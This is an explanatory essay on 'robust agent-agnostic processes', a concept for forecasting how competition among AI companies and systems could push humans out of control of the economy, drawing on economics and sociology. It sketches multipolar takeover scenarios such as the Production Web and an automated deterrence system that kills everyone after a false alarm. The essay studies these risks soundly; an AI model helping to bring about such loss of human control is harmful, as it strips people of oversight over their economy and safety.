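# Robust agent-agnostic processes and the forecasting of AI institutions

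## What is a robust agent-agnostic process?

A robust agent-agnostic process (RAAP) is a process that tends to reach the same outcome despite disturbances and regardless of which agents carry out its steps. An agent here is anything that makes decisions, such as a person, a company, a state or an AI system. The AI researcher Andrew Critch introduced the term in March 2021 in an online post, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. He credited Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who had written on the political economy of machine learning, with input on the concept.

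Critch was writing for people who study whether AI could wipe out humanity. Accounts of how that might happen usually have a culprit, such as a machine with the wrong goals or a person who misuses it, but his stories have none. In the best known, the Production Web, companies automate to keep up with one another until humans no longer control the economy. In a shorter one, two countries each build an AI system to monitor the other's weapons, and each threatens annihilation if attacked. The system retaliates automatically in one version, while in the other human officers watch its output and have public orders to retaliate. In both versions, a system malfunctions and reports an attack that never happened, and everyone dies. For Critch, the process in both is the practice of deterring major threats with major threats, and it makes little difference whether a person or a machine carries out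 the retaliation.

He stipulates that ending. A story can illustrate how a process might be agent-agnostic, but whether a real process is agent-agnostic depends on the facts about that process. In at least one real case, it may have mattered a great deal who was on duty. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov saw a warning of incoming American missiles, judged it false and reported a malfunction.

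Arguments about RAAPs often use two terms. A "multipolar" world has several powerful AI developers, states or systems and no single dominant one, while a "unipolar" world has one that dominates. "Intent alignment" means that an AI system tries to do what its owner or user wants, as the alignment researcher Paul Christiano explained on Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP (2021). Such a system can still make mistakes. In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), Christiano gives the example of an assistant that is aligned but buys apples because it wrongly believes its owner wants them. Intent alignment describes one system's relation to its owner, so it leaves open what happens when many such systems, each serving a different owner, compete. Critch's concept addresses that question, and Christiano, among others, doubts that this competition is as dangerous as Critch thinks.

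### The walk to the restaurant

Critch illustrates such a process with a group of people walking to a restaurant. The walk is robust because if something distracts one of them and she wanders off, the others keep heading for the restaurant and she takes steps to catch up. It is agent-agnostic because it does not depend much on who leads and who follows. Whoever is in front takes more responsibility for the route, and whoever is at the back mostly follows, but different people are in front at different times and the group still arrives.

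A RAAP must be both robust and agent-agnostic, and a process can have one property without the other. A company whose founder brings it back to her plan after every setback is robust, but it depends entirely on her. A row of dominoes is agent-agnostic because anyone can push the first tile, but it isn't robust because one missing tile stops the run.

Everyone on the walk wants to eat at the restaurant. Critch shuffles the walkers among the roles but does not replace them with strangers who would rather go home. The example therefore gives no support to the stronger claim that people usually want to make about AI companies, that leaders with different aims would end up doing the same thing.

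Critch also draws a lesson from the example about how to intervene. If you only want to keep one person away from the restaurant, persuading the whole group to go elsewhere can be easier than separating that person from the others. The group's consensus is fragile, and offering everyone a new reading of what they agreed ("we said we'd eat together, and the noodle place is closer") may take less effort than pressing one member to go against the plan. Critch suspects that, similarly, aligning or shutting down particular AI systems or companies would not be enough to avert a disaster, and might even be harder than changing the structure around all of them.

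Going from friends to rival companies is a big leap, because friends can settle the matter in a minute and care more about staying together than about which table they get. Rival companies have neither advantage. In both cases, though, a move that would badly harm one member if she made it alone may do her little harm if everybody makes it.

### What keeps the process on course

Critch argues that a robust process of this kind probably has a control loop behind it, meaning feedback that pushes the process back on course when something disturbs it. A thermostat is the textbook example. On the walk, the feedback comes from the straggler, who sees the gap widen and speeds up. In an economy, Critch suggests it comes from competitive pressure, as faster ways of producing things spread and slower ones disappear, either because companies copy the winners or because the losers close.

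The loop would make the concept useful for forecasting, because someone who has found it can predict some features of the future without knowing the sequence of events that will produce them. In Critch's example, competition to produce faster would lead companies to automate both management and engineering, and an observer could foresee this without knowing which would come first.

The accuracy of such a forecast depends on how strong the loop is. A forum reviewer of Critch's post, who assigned it to everyone they mentored, was still unconvinced by its assumption that a large part of the economy always can and does make the most efficient change available. The reviewer pointed out that big companies can stay inefficient for a long time and that customers can revolt. This seems right, and it means that much of the argument depends on how strong competitive pressure is in a given industry,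 since hardly anyone denies that the pressure exists.

Critch was not sure that "robust" was the right word and asked his readers whether "resilient" would be better. He gave no reason, but the restaurant example suggests one. In everyday use, a robust thing holds its position under pressure, while a resilient thing gives way and then recovers. The distracted walker leaves the group and then comes back, which is closer to resilience. The choice of word affects what counts as evidence. If RAAPs are resilient, a company that slows down for six months and then returns to the pace of its rivals fits the theory. But this could excuse any failed prediction, unless the forecaster says beforehand how long the return should take.

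The 2021 definition sets no such limits. Critch requires only that the process be "not particularly sensitive" to who does what, so a process can be a RAAP to a greater or lesser degree, and later definitions could be more precise.

### Mechanisms, fields and roles

Critch traces the loops to a causal chain in which mechanisms cause fields, and fields cause RAAPs. "Mechanism" comes from economics, where mechanism design is the study of how to write the rules of an interaction, such as an auction, so that participants who follow their own interests produce a result the designer wants. "Field" comes from sociology, where it means roughly a social arena in which the surrounding structure, rather than free choice or chance, explains what people want and do. Structure here covers the rules, incentives, roles and flows of resources that agents face, as distinct from their own aims.

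To see how the links might fit together, suppose a city gives its cleaning contract each year to the lowest bidder. That rule is the mechanism. It makes the bidders a field, in which the best explanation of any firm's wages is what its rivals pay. The field produces a process in which wages fall slowly towards the legal minimum, whichever firm wins this year. Appealing to the current winner's conscience will do little, since a firm that pays more will probably lose the next round, but a minimum wage clause in the contract could stop the fall at once. This is why Critch treats preventing harmful RAAPs, and creating safe ones, as a problem of mechanism design. However, he states the chain in a single sentence and doesn't explain when a field produces a RAAP and when it doesn't.

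Gilbert, commenting under the post as tkgilbert, emphasized the middle of this chain. He used "agent-agnostic" to mean that in some settings, roles such as producer and consumer explain the major decisions better than the particular agents do. To understand how a world of many AI developers could fail, he would look first at the market as a whole. He would ask whether there are monopolies, where regulation comes in, whether the companies are likely to capture the regulators, and whether unions exist. He thought the actions of particular firms would not be a sufficient explanation. He expected the most likely route to disaster to be some form of market failure, which might call for new grounds for antitrust action against AI firms.

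Gilbert's idea differs somewhat from Critch's. Gilbert is describing decisions behind "path-dependent" behaviour, which ordinarily means that early events shape the outcome, whereas in Critch's stories different early events lead to the same outcome. The two ideas are compatible if early events fix the structure of a market, after which the firms in it become more or less interchangeable. In that case, individual people and companies may matter a lot before that structure is fixed.

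If structure does so much of the work, it is tempting to treat the process itself as a kind of agent that uses companies as its limbs. Critch offers a definition for readers who want one. An agent *R* is a RAAP running on host agents *A*₁, …, *A*ₙ if two conditions hold:

- The boundary between *R* and its environment cuts across the boundaries of the hosts, so that *R* includes some of what goes on in each host and excludes the rest.
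- *R* tends to keep functioning when someone interferes with it at the level of one of the hosts.

A company comes close to meeting both conditions. It includes what its employees do at work but not their home lives, and it survives when one of them resigns. The second condition covers interference with only one host, so a process that meets it may or may not survive interference with most of its hosts.

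Critch thinks treating RAAPs as agents might lead to interesting research, but he advises against it when reading his post because it would cause more confusion than it is worth. He wants readers to get into the habit of looking for control loops that are not contained within any one person, company or machine. His advice seems sound, because agents have aims, and it is hard to call competition an agent without starting to ask what its aims are.

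### Related ideas

Critch presented the concept as one of several related ones. The closest is structural risk, which Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, add to the two usual categories of accident and misuse. Their main example is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. The car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the project. Better engineers might have helped, but they would have faced the same incentives. Zwetsloot and Dafoe propose that in many situations, changing one agent's behaviour barely changes the level of risk, just as after an avalanche it can be more useful to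 ask why the slope was so steep than what set the snow off.

Jess Whittlestone and a co-author, in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* (2022), added that "structural" describes a perspective one can take on any risk, including accidents and misuse, so it makes little sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural. In a footnote to the avalanche comparison, they called it "essentially the same idea" as a RAAP. The two are very close, but the avalanche has no control loop. Many different hikers could set it off, which makes it agent-agnostic, but nothing steers the snow back towards the valley if it stops halfway. Critch likewise found structural risk fairly agent-agnostic but thought that its proponents paid little attention to the loops that make such processes persist.

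The terms "structural" and "RAAP" also differ in what they imply about blame. In a comment on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah wrote that, to him, "structural" suggests that no specific person or organisation was in the wrong. Calling a process a RAAP doesn't suggest this. Everyone involved may have behaved disgracefully, even if other people in their places would have produced the same result.

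Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, described a related concept that he called "Moloch", after a poem by Allen Ginsberg. Moloch is whatever keeps a system going when everyone in it hates it. For example, a factory owner who would like to pay better wages cannot, because a rival with lower costs would put him out of business, and the rival is in the same position. Moloch always leaves people worse off than they could have been, whereas a RAAP can have any outcome, including one that delights the people in it.

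Alexander's other idea is the ascended economy, which he described in Slate Star Codex's *Ascended Economy?* (2016). He imagines a battery company that replaces its inventor, then its workers, its chief executive and its owners with algorithms, and ends up selling batteries only to other automated companies. Once every company has done this, the economy grows without serving anybody. A RAAP is a process that might produce an ascended economy or some other outcome. Alexander doubted that an ascended economy would ever come about. He expected companies to keep serving humans unless something went wrong by accident, and thought that superintelligent AI would probably transform the world from inside a laboratory before anyone had time to build a whole economy around it.

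The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky uses "inadequate equilibria" to mean situations that are plainly worse than an available alternative but that no one can escape by acting alone. For example, buyers and sellers stay on a poor classified-ads site because the other group is there. Critch reads Yudkowsky as describing how society gets stuck with bad RAAPs. In an equilibrium, however, behavior stays the same because no one gains by changing first, while the participants in a RAAP may change what they do every week, as companies in a technology race do, with only the overall direction staying the same.

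### Good processes, and what is left for agents

The definition of a RAAP does not require it to be harmful. Critch endorses a proposal by Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield for market-like competition to supply regulation for AI, which he sees as an attempt to start a RAAP that would protect society. He also points to high-reliability organisations, which is what social scientists call organisations that do dangerous work with very few accidents. On an aircraft carrier, a classic case, the crew turns over constantly, but the flight deck stays comparatively safe because the procedures and cross-checks remain when people leave. Such organisations aim to be safe regardless of who is on duty. Races between companies need not end badly either. Critch cites policy research that found historical precedents for races to the top and to the middle as well as to the bottom.

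Critch meant the concept to complement attention to particular people, companies and AI systems. He compared the agent-focused and agent-agnostic views to chemistry and biology, which both describe the human body without contradicting each other. The agent-focused remedy is to make sure that every agent has a strong enough preference against pushing humans aside, while the agent-agnostic remedy is to reduce competitive pressure to a tolerable level and introduce more cooperative ways of interacting. Critch called both remedies valuable and arguably necessary. Another reader of the post granted that structural problems exist but argued that the biggest dangers from AI come from agents and that the post distracted from them. Critch conceded that the agent-agnostic remedy was unfinished, because nobody had yet worked out what level of competition would be tolerable in any given industry, or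 what the companies in it would need to see before they accepted a new arrangement as more cooperative than the old one.

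## What could make an outcome independent of who is in charge?

Critch names competitive pressure as the control loop behind the Production Web, but he says little about how it acts on a company whose leader wants something else. Economists and sociologists studied versions of that question for decades, mostly without AI in mind, and four mechanisms stand out in their work. A leader who departs from the usual course may see her company shrink relative to its rivals (selection), be unable to pay for her plans (constraint), end up doing what everyone else does anyway (imitation, along with legal and professional pressure), or lose her job to someone else (replacement).

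It matters which mechanism is at work. Under selection, a company's leader can run it as she likes but can't change the make-up of the industry, whereas under replacement the company carries on as before without her. The mechanisms also work at different speeds and fail under different conditions. "Competition will force them to" is therefore a weak argument unless the person making it explains how.

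### Selection

Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, proposed to explain what firms do without referring to their reasoning. Firms that make a profit survive and firms that make losses disappear, however the survivors came to act as they did. Economists at the time usually assumed that firms maximised profit, but Alchian objected that this gives a firm nothing to act on under uncertainty. Each plan has a range of possible results, and the ranges overlap. If one plan has a higher average profit but might ruin the firm, and another is safer with a lower average, the choice depends on which range of results the firm prefers, and "maximise profit" doesn't settle it.

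He illustrates this with thousands of travellers who set out from Chicago, each on a road picked at random. Only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road it is can predict where the traffic will be once the tanks run dry, even though the travellers don't know and never change course. If someone then moves the petrol to a different road, traffic reappears there because the drivers stranded on it can move again. Replacing every driver with a stranger would leave the same road busy. The process is about as agent-agnostic as a process can be, yet whoever decides where the petrol goes controls the outcome.

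The prediction applies to the population of travellers, not to any one of them. Alchian infers that people's reports about their own decisions may not reveal how the population will change. Suppose that wages rise and every employer says in a survey that higher wages don't affect how many people he hires. Even if they are all telling the truth, firms that happen to use less labour will have lower costs, so more of them will survive, and the average firm will use less labour. Similarly, the head of an AI company could honestly say that her rivals don't influence her, and the industry could still drift towards companies unlike hers.

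Alchian separated the chance that someone tries a way of doing business from the chance that it survives once tried. Selection acts only on what somebody has tried. With thousands of travellers, some are bound to take the right road. But if only five travellers chose at random among ten roads, the chance that none of them took the right one would be 0.9⁵, or about 59%. A small industry is like the group of five, so it matters again who runs the firms.

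A company's long survival is also weak evidence that it does anything right, unless we know how many companies started. Alchian illustrates this with an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day, and each pair plays until the two are level again. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. If the players left the game to their heirs, about a dozen pairs would still be playing after a thousand years.

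Alchian accepted that firms also adapt on purpose. In *The Population Ecology of Organizations* (1977), the sociologists Hannan and Freeman suggested that deliberate adaptation explains less than people suppose because organisations are bad at changing. Hannan wondered why so many organisations failed if they were as flexible as most theories assumed. According to a Stanford GSB profile (2002), his explanation is that people value organisations that are reliable and can account for what they do. The predictable routines that make an organisation reliable also make it rigid. In the later version of the theory, as Kelly and Amburgey (1991) describe it, formal goals and standard routines make a structure reproducible, reproducible structures are inert, and inert organisations attempt fundamental change less often. Those that attempt it anyway become more likely to fail.

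Singh (1990) describes early work in organisational ecology as holding that an industry changes mainly because new organisations appear and old ones die. By 1991, according to Kelly and Amburgey, organisational ecologists were giving equal weight to the changes that existing organisations make themselves.

Inertia only partly supports the claim that leaders don't matter, because it limits a company's current leaders but preserves the influence of its founders. A new chief executive who inherits a large, old company may hardly be able to change it. But if the founders built its routines around careful testing, inertia will keep it careful long after a more impatient person takes over, and the mix of companies in the industry will partly reflect who founded them. This fits Gilbert's remark about path dependence rather well, since the founders had a freedom that their successors lack.

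### How large the advantage has to be

Whether selection matters to a forecast depends on a number that people who invoke it seldom give. Suppose that an industry contains cautious companies and fast companies, and that the two groups start out equal in total size. The cautious companies double every year. The fast ones spend less on checking their work and grow 2.5 times. Nobody changes strategy and nobody goes bankrupt. After *t* years the fast group is (2.5 / 2)ᵗ = 1.25ᵗ times as large as the cautious group, so the cautious share of the industry is

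1 / (1 + 1.25ᵗ)

The cautious companies' share falls to about 25% after five years and 10% after ten. By then they are 1,024 times their original size, so the people who run them might understandably think that caution is working. Their share has fallen only because the fast companies have grown to more than 9,500 times their own original size.

If fast companies grow only 1% more than cautious ones each year, the cautious share is still above 47% after ten years. The table gives some values in between, where "advantage" is how much more the fast group multiplies in a year than the cautious group.

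| Yearly advantage of fast companies | Cautious share after 5 years | Cautious share after 10 years | Years until the share falls to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 48.8% | 47.5% | 221 |
| 5% | 43.9% | 38.0% | 45 |
| 10% | 38.3% | 27.8% | 23 |
| 25% | 24.7% | 9.7% | 10 |

All four rows describe the same process with the same eventual result, but in the first row its effect over the next decade is negligible. Someone who predicts that selection alone will reduce cautious companies from half of an industry to a tenth of it within ten years is implicitly claiming an advantage of about 25% a year, and should be able to explain its source. Christiano and Critch disagree partly about how large this advantage is.

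The example also assumes that the fast companies keep their advantage every year. Suppose instead that an accident happens every fourth year, and regulators stop all the fast companies from growing for that whole year. Over four years the fast group then grows by a factor of 2.5³ ≈ 15.6 and the cautious group by a factor of 2⁴ = 16, so the cautious companies slowly win even though they grow more slowly in three years out of four.

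How much the share of fast companies matters depends on the outcome. If the concern is that the typical product will be badly tested, the share is the right measure. If a single careless company could cause the harm, the danger exists from the start, when half the industry is fast, and it hardly matters whether selection later raises that share to nine tenths.

### Do companies have to be efficient?

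The reviewer who doubted Critch's assumption about efficiency objected to specific steps in the scenarios. In Critch's 2021 post, nearly every company replaces its managers once software can do their jobs, and automated institutions replace human ones, such as banks, that can't keep pace. The reviewer raised inefficient large firms and rebellious customers as objections, but expected that more work on the scenarios could deal with most such factors.

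The best reply comes from Alchian, seventy years earlier. Selection doesn't require a company to be efficient, only to do better than its actual competitors. Alchian compares this to a race, which somebody wins even when every runner is slow. An industry full of wasteful companies can still shift towards the slightly less wasteful ones. So Critch's argument doesn't require companies to always make the most efficient change available, only that they differ and that the difference is large enough to show up in time.

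This answers the general point about inefficiency but doesn't cover every case. Alchian's test for survival is only that a company makes a positive profit. A monopolist can pass it while spending freely on caution, or on a grand headquarters, because no close rival can take its customers. A company whose owners accept modest returns, such as a family or a foundation, can pass it too. It will lose share to faster-growing rivals, as in the example above, but Alchian's argument doesn't imply that it must close. Legal protection has a similar effect, since a patent or a licence keeps rivals out, and a government that always rescues a failing company exempts it from selection.

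The reply from relative efficiency does not answer the objection that customers may resist automation. In Alchian's account, the firms that survive are the profitable ones, which need not be the fastest producers. If enough buyers refuse to deal with automated companies, selection favours firms that keep their human staff. Customer resistance could therefore reverse the process without weakening competition. Critch describes the loop as eliminating slower ways of producing things, but it does so only while speed is profitable.

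### Constraint

A leader may also have less room to choose than her position suggests. In *Irrational Behavior and Economic Theory* (1962), the economist Gary Becker took this idea to an extreme by asking what would be left of the theory of markets if people chose at random.

Rather a lot, it turns out. Take a shopper with $20 a week to spend on onions and other food, both at $1 a unit, who spends a random share of the money on onions. On average she buys 10 onions and 10 units of everything else. If the price of onions goes up to $2, the same random habit gets her 5 onions on average. She has no plan to economise, but her money no longer stretches as far. In symbols, with income *I*, price *p* and an average share *a* of income going to onions, average demand is

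*aI* / *p*

which falls as *p* rises. Becker took every share between nothing and everything to be equally likely, so that *a* is one half. Peck (2006) points out that the formula doesn't depend on this. The shares can follow any distribution that has an average.

Sundstrom (2014) explains that Becker's result holds even when someone compensates the shopper for the purchasing power she lost when onions became more expensive. In the example, she would need $30 to afford her old average basket at the new prices. Given $30, she buys 7.5 onions and 15 units of other food on average, so she still buys fewer onions than she did before the price rose.

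Becker's argument about sellers is somewhat different, but it also doesn't depend on what anyone wants. No firm can run at a loss forever. At a higher price, more ways of producing something are profitable, so more firms can stay in the market and supply rises.

Becker meant this as a defence of standard economics, which could go on assuming that people are rational because the market-level results were the same either way. Shalizi's *Of Microfoundations (In Memoriam Gary Becker)* (2018) argues instead that if random shoppers produce the same market as rational ones, then the constraints explain the results, and the constraints are institutions. People can't spend more than they have, and firms can't lose money indefinitely, because of how a capitalist economy works. A society with other institutions would have different regularities. Moscati and Tubaro's *Becker random behavior and the as-if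 defense of rational choice theory* (2011) surveys six experiments that used Becker's random consumer, and also finds his result a weak defence of rational choice.

Shalizi's reading seems correct, and it is the more useful one for RAAPs. It puts the cause in the structure, where Critch wants it, and shows how leaders with quite different aims could move in the same direction at once. For example, if a month of extra safety testing costs a company more because its rivals are moving faster, companies will tend to do less testing, including those whose leaders value it highly. Budgets push all of them the same way when prices change, but the companies may still do different amounts of testing.

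The result is also about averages. If the price of onions doubles, with no increase in her budget to compensate, a single random shopper still has a one in four chance of buying more of them, because she happened to spend little on them the week before. Such accidents cancel out among ten thousand shoppers, but they may not among half a dozen companies, which is roughly the number that matters in some industries. One leader's spending decisions may then be visible in the total.

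Leaders are least constrained where money is plentiful. A company with monopoly profits can spend more on its leader's preferences than a company with thin margins can. Firms can't run at a loss forever, but patient investors can keep a loss-making company going for many years, and during that time the limit on its leader is what the investors will tolerate.

### Imitation, coercion and professional norms

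The sociologist Walter Powell used to see brightly dressed students dash into the bathrooms before job interviews and come out in muted business clothes, according to Stanford GSB's *Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity*. He and his colleague Paul DiMaggio wanted to know what makes people and organisations grow alike in this way. In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), they argued that once a set of organisations forms a recognisable field, its members become more alike even as each tries to change for good reasons of its own.

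"The Iron Cage Revisited" (DiMaggio and Powell, 1983) describes three pressures that make organisations alike. Coercive pressure comes from governments and from other organisations that a firm depends on. If a large customer buys only from suppliers with a certified safety procedure, its suppliers will soon have one. Mimetic pressure comes from uncertainty, since managers who can't tell what works copy organisations that appear to be succeeding. Normative pressure comes from the professions. Lawyers, accountants and engineers learn the same methods at similar universities and take them from one employer to the next, so two companies that never copy each other may still adopt the same practices through the people they hire.

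Alchian had already noticed the second of these. He wrote that when nobody can calculate the best course, firms copy whatever the successful ones seem to have in common, which produces conventions such as the standard markup. Copying also relieves people of having to decide, and it gives managers an excuse if they fail, when breaking with custom would have made them look reckless. But Alchian thought profit still separated good habits from bad ones. DiMaggio and Powell thought that by their time the state and the professions had replaced the market as the main force making organisations alike, so organisations could converge on a practice without it making any of them more efficient.

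Imitation makes an outcome independent of leaders in a way that selection doesn't. Under selection, a leader who runs her company differently keeps doing so while it loses ground, but under imitation she comes to run it as others run theirs. Her successor would face the same regulators, hire from the same professions and be just as unsure what works, and so would probably make similar decisions. Critch's stories include both processes. In one version of the Production Web, new automated systems make the banks irrelevant, and in another some of the banks automate themselves. Critch argues that the result is the same in both. The timing could easily differ, though, since a bank can copy a rival within months, whereas better banks might take decades to outgrow it.

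But companies that copy the leading firm will copy its caution if it is cautious, and a profession can spread strict testing as readily as shortcuts. The organisation that others copy therefore has a good deal of influence, particularly early on. Who ran the first organisation in a field can matter a great deal, even if it matters very little who runs the tenth-largest. Copying can also be shallow, because it is easier to set up a department with the same name as a rival's than to give it the same authority. If Hannan and Freeman are right about inertia, we should expect many organisations to copy only the name.

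DiMaggio and Powell's argument also suggests when to expect companies to grow less alike. Managers have less reason to copy others when they can quickly measure what works. Coercion is weaker when companies depend on different customers and governments, and professional norms are weaker in a young field that hasn't yet settled how to train its people. A founder who can't be dismissed can risk looking eccentric. The law can also protect difference, for instance by letting a company put a social purpose into its charter, which its directors can cite to justify departing from what other companies do. The theory allows for AI companies either to have grown alike or to have stayed different, so their record has to be checked to find out which has happened.

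### Replacement

In the cases so far the leader keeps her job, but often she would lose it. A chief executive answers to a board, the board answers to shareholders, and the company needs staff willing to stay. If all of these people want the company to go in one direction, a leader who takes it in another may not last long, and they will look for a successor who agrees with them.

The classic account of where such power comes from is Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik's *The External Control of Organizations* (1978). Its starting points, as summarised in *More than a Metaphor* (Wry et al., 2013), are that a company's environment consists of other organisations with their own interests, and that those controlling something the company can't do without have power over it and can limit what it does. This approach, known as resource dependence, directs attention to the supplier of a scarce part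 or the investor who provides the next round of money, rather than the personality of whoever is in charge.

The people a company depends on can also influence who leads it. An investor whose money the company needs can ask for a board seat as a condition of investing, and then help decide who runs the company. Most of the effect probably comes before anyone is dismissed, because boards pick from candidates who already look suitable, and ambitious managers learn what suitable means. A candidate with very different aims may not apply, or may keep them to herself and realize after some years in the job that she has never acted on them. Staff with rare skills have similar power. If they would leave under a certain kind of leader, a board that depends on them has good reason not to appoint one.

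Changes of leadership are hard to interpret. When one chief executive replaces another and little changes, the job may leave no room for personal aims. Or it may leave plenty of room, and the board may have chosen two people with the same aims. In the second case, an outsider with different aims could have made a large difference if appointed.

However, Pfeffer and Salancik also listed strategies that firms use to limit the power others have over them. A company can find a second supplier or buy the one it has, and it can offer a powerful outsider a seat on the board in the hope of making an ally. A capable leader may therefore be able to loosen the constraints that would otherwise have led to her removal.

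Replacement most obviously fails when a founder controls the votes. Some companies issue two classes of share, one of which carries ten votes for every vote of the other. A founder who holds all the ten-vote shares needs just over one eleventh of the company, about 9.1%, to have a majority of the votes, and then nobody can outvote her. People can still constrain her by refusing to lend her money or work for her. Monopoly profits also help a leader stay in place, because a company that can pay for its own growth doesn't need an investor who would ask for a board seat. Legal protection can have the same effect, if a charter lets a foundation or trust with no stake in the profits choose the directors.

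Patient owners are a less clear-cut case, because an owner who is in no hurry for profit may leave a cautious chief executive alone for decades but can still dismiss her for any reason. The company's course then depends very little on who the chief executive is and a great deal on who owns it. More generally, replacing leaders can make an outcome independent of who the leader is only by making it depend on those who appoint them. The outcome becomes independent of everybody only if something else, such as competition among investors, also constrains those who make the appointments.

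## How can one tell whether a process is really agent-agnostic?

Selection, constraint, imitation and replacement could each make an outcome depend very little on who is in charge. The most direct way to find out whether they do so in a particular case is to replace the agents, keep the structure the same, and see whether the outcome changes. This can be called the substitution test.

The test is nearly impossible to run on a real industry. Nobody can run a large company for a year under a new chief executive and then rerun the same year under the old one. Even the sudden death of a leader only approximates this. But researchers can replace every participant in artificial markets and AI systems while keeping the rules the same.

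### What to settle before the test

"Competition lowers safety standards, whoever runs the companies" is too vague to test. Consider again the city that gives its cleaning contract each year to the lowest bidder, so that wages fall towards the legal minimum. Someone who thinks this process is agent-agnostic should be able to fill in five blanks, for example like this:

- Outcome: the contractor's wages come within 5% of the legal minimum.
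- Range of agents: any of the twenty commercial firms with a licence to bid, under any owner.
- Structure held fixed: the lowest bid wins, and the minimum wage doesn't change.
- Time window: six years.
- Control loop: a firm that pays more has to bid higher, and so loses the next round.

Whether a process counts as agent-agnostic can depend on which agents are considered and how the outcome is specified. Suppose a charity gets a licence and tops up its cleaners' wages from donations. It can bid low and still pay well, so the process isn't agent-agnostic across all bidders, though it may still be across commercial ones. If the outcome were only that wages fall a little, the prediction would be so easy to satisfy that its success would mean little.

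Naming the control loop helps because an observer can check it separately, even when nobody can swap the agents. If wages fall even though firms that pay more keep winning the contract, the prediction came true for some other reason, and there are weaker grounds for trusting it next time.

### Sensitive and insensitive causes

The substitution test measures what Woodward (2006), in *Sensitive and Insensitive Causation*, calls sensitivity. A causal claim is sensitive if it holds in the actual circumstances but would stop holding if they were somewhat different. Woodward borrows an example from the philosopher David Lewis, who imagines writing a letter of recommendation that gets someone a job. The person who would otherwise have had the job moves elsewhere, marries someone else and has children who would not otherwise have existed, and who eventually die. Their deaths depend on the letter,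 but many small changes would have broken the chain of events. Shooting someone at point-blank range is an insensitive cause of death, because only something remarkable would save the victim.

In Woodward's terms, a process is agent-agnostic if its structure is an insensitive cause of the outcome, meaning here that the structure would still produce the outcome if the agents were different. Sensitivity comes in degrees. Woodward gives the example of a gene that produces a certain trait only if the embryo's average temperature stays between 15°C and 18°C in its first week. A gene that produced the trait across a much wider range would be a less sensitive cause. Similarly, a process might give the same result under any chief executive the board would consider, but a different result under someone it would never appoint.

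People will disagree about which replacements are too far-fetched to count. Woodward handles this by specifying the change and asking only what would happen if it were made. Two people can disagree about whether a pacifist could ever come to run an arms company and still agree about what the company would do if one did.

He also notes that we treat a causal link as especially sensitive when it would break if somebody chose differently. Suppose Billy shoots down an enemy pilot who was about to attack Suzy, and Suzy then bombs her target. Many people hesitate to say that Billy caused the bombing, since Suzy might have changed her mind. The hesitation probably fades if Suzy's plane and the enemy's are both preprogrammed drones. This may be why the claim that leaders are interchangeable meets so much resistance, since any of them could have refused. But the substitution test concerns what the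 people who might hold the job would do, even if they are free to do something else.

Whether a process passes the test also depends on how precisely one describes the outcome. A rock thrown at a bottle is an insensitive cause of its shattering but a very sensitive cause of its shattering into exactly these pieces. A forecaster can therefore make almost any process look agent-agnostic by describing its outcome broadly enough.

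Swapping the agents can show that an outcome doesn't depend on them, but to show that a structure explains the outcome, one also has to change the structure and see the outcome change. Suppose companies would have replaced typewriters with computers under any manager, and just as quickly without rivals. Then competition doesn't explain the switch, even though it would have happened whoever the managers were.

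Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit's *Program Explanation* (1990) defends an idea that corresponds roughly to the "agent-agnostic" half of the term RAAP: an explanation can leave out which particular thing caused an event. When boiling water cracks a sealed flask, some molecule strikes the glass at the crucial spot, but the water's temperature made it nearly certain that one would. Jackson and Pettit say that the temperature "programs for" the crack. This process is agent-agnostic but not robust, because nothing in the flask would correct a disturbance.

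Elliott Sober's *Equilibrium Explanation* (1983) discusses the biologist R. A. Fisher's account of why many species have about as many males as females. If males become rare, parents who produce more sons have more grandchildren on average, so the tendency to have sons spreads until males are no longer rare. The same happens in reverse if females become rare. This explanation includes the control loop that restores the balance, and it doesn't depend on where the population began. But it covers only starting points from which the loop can bring the population back, and people who forecast the behaviour of industries should state the same kind of limit.

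### The same leaders in two structures

The following numbers are invented. They give the chance that each of two leaders would release a risky product, first with competitors and then with a monopoly.

| Chance of release (invented) | Leader A | Leader B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| Monopoly | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

Replacing A with B lowers the chance of a release by 5 percentage points under competition and by 40 under monopoly, so how much the choice of leader matters depends on the structure. The effect of the structure also depends on the leader. Ending competition lowers the chance by 30 points if A is in charge and by 65 if B is, because B is more likely to use the freedom to hold back a release.

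The difference in the first row is small partly because both numbers are close to 1, which leaves them little room to differ. Comparing odds allows for this, and the pattern remains. The odds of a release are 1.6 times as high under A as under B with competition, and 6 times as high with a monopoly.

The leaders would matter even less if the outcome were defined more broadly, as the release of the product by at least one of three competing companies. If the companies decide independently, the chance of this is 99.9% when all three leaders are like A and 99.7% when all are like B. So a company's leader may have some influence over what the company does but almost none over whether the product reaches the public.

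Small differences are also hard to detect. By the usual statistical standards, an observer would need about 20 decisions by each leader to have a good chance of noticing the difference under monopoly, but nearly 700 by each under competition. No AI company makes 700 comparable releases under one chief executive. If someone compares two leaders in a competitive industry and finds no difference, there may be none, or there may have been too few cases to detect it.

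### Markets full of random traders

The best-known substitution test grew out of the stock market crash of 1987. According to Sunder (2022), in *The Importance of Structural Rationality*, many people blamed computer trading for the crash, but he was sceptical. He set up a course on computer trading at Carnegie Mellon University, where his students first traded with each other by hand and then wrote programs to trade for them. The students wanted their teachers to enter a program too, so Sunder and his colleague Dan Gode wrote one with a single line of code that chose its prices at random.

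The market was a double auction, in which buyers post bids, sellers post asking prices, and a trade happens whenever a bid meets or exceeds an asking price. Each buyer knew what a unit was worth to her, and each seller knew what it cost him. *Agent-Based Models and Human Subject Experiments* (Duffy 2006) describes the published version, which had six buying programs and six selling programs. In one setup, the programs picked any price from 0 to 200. In the other, buyers never bid above a unit's value to them and sellers never asked for less than its cost. Success was measured by efficiency, the traders' total profit as a share of the most they could have made.

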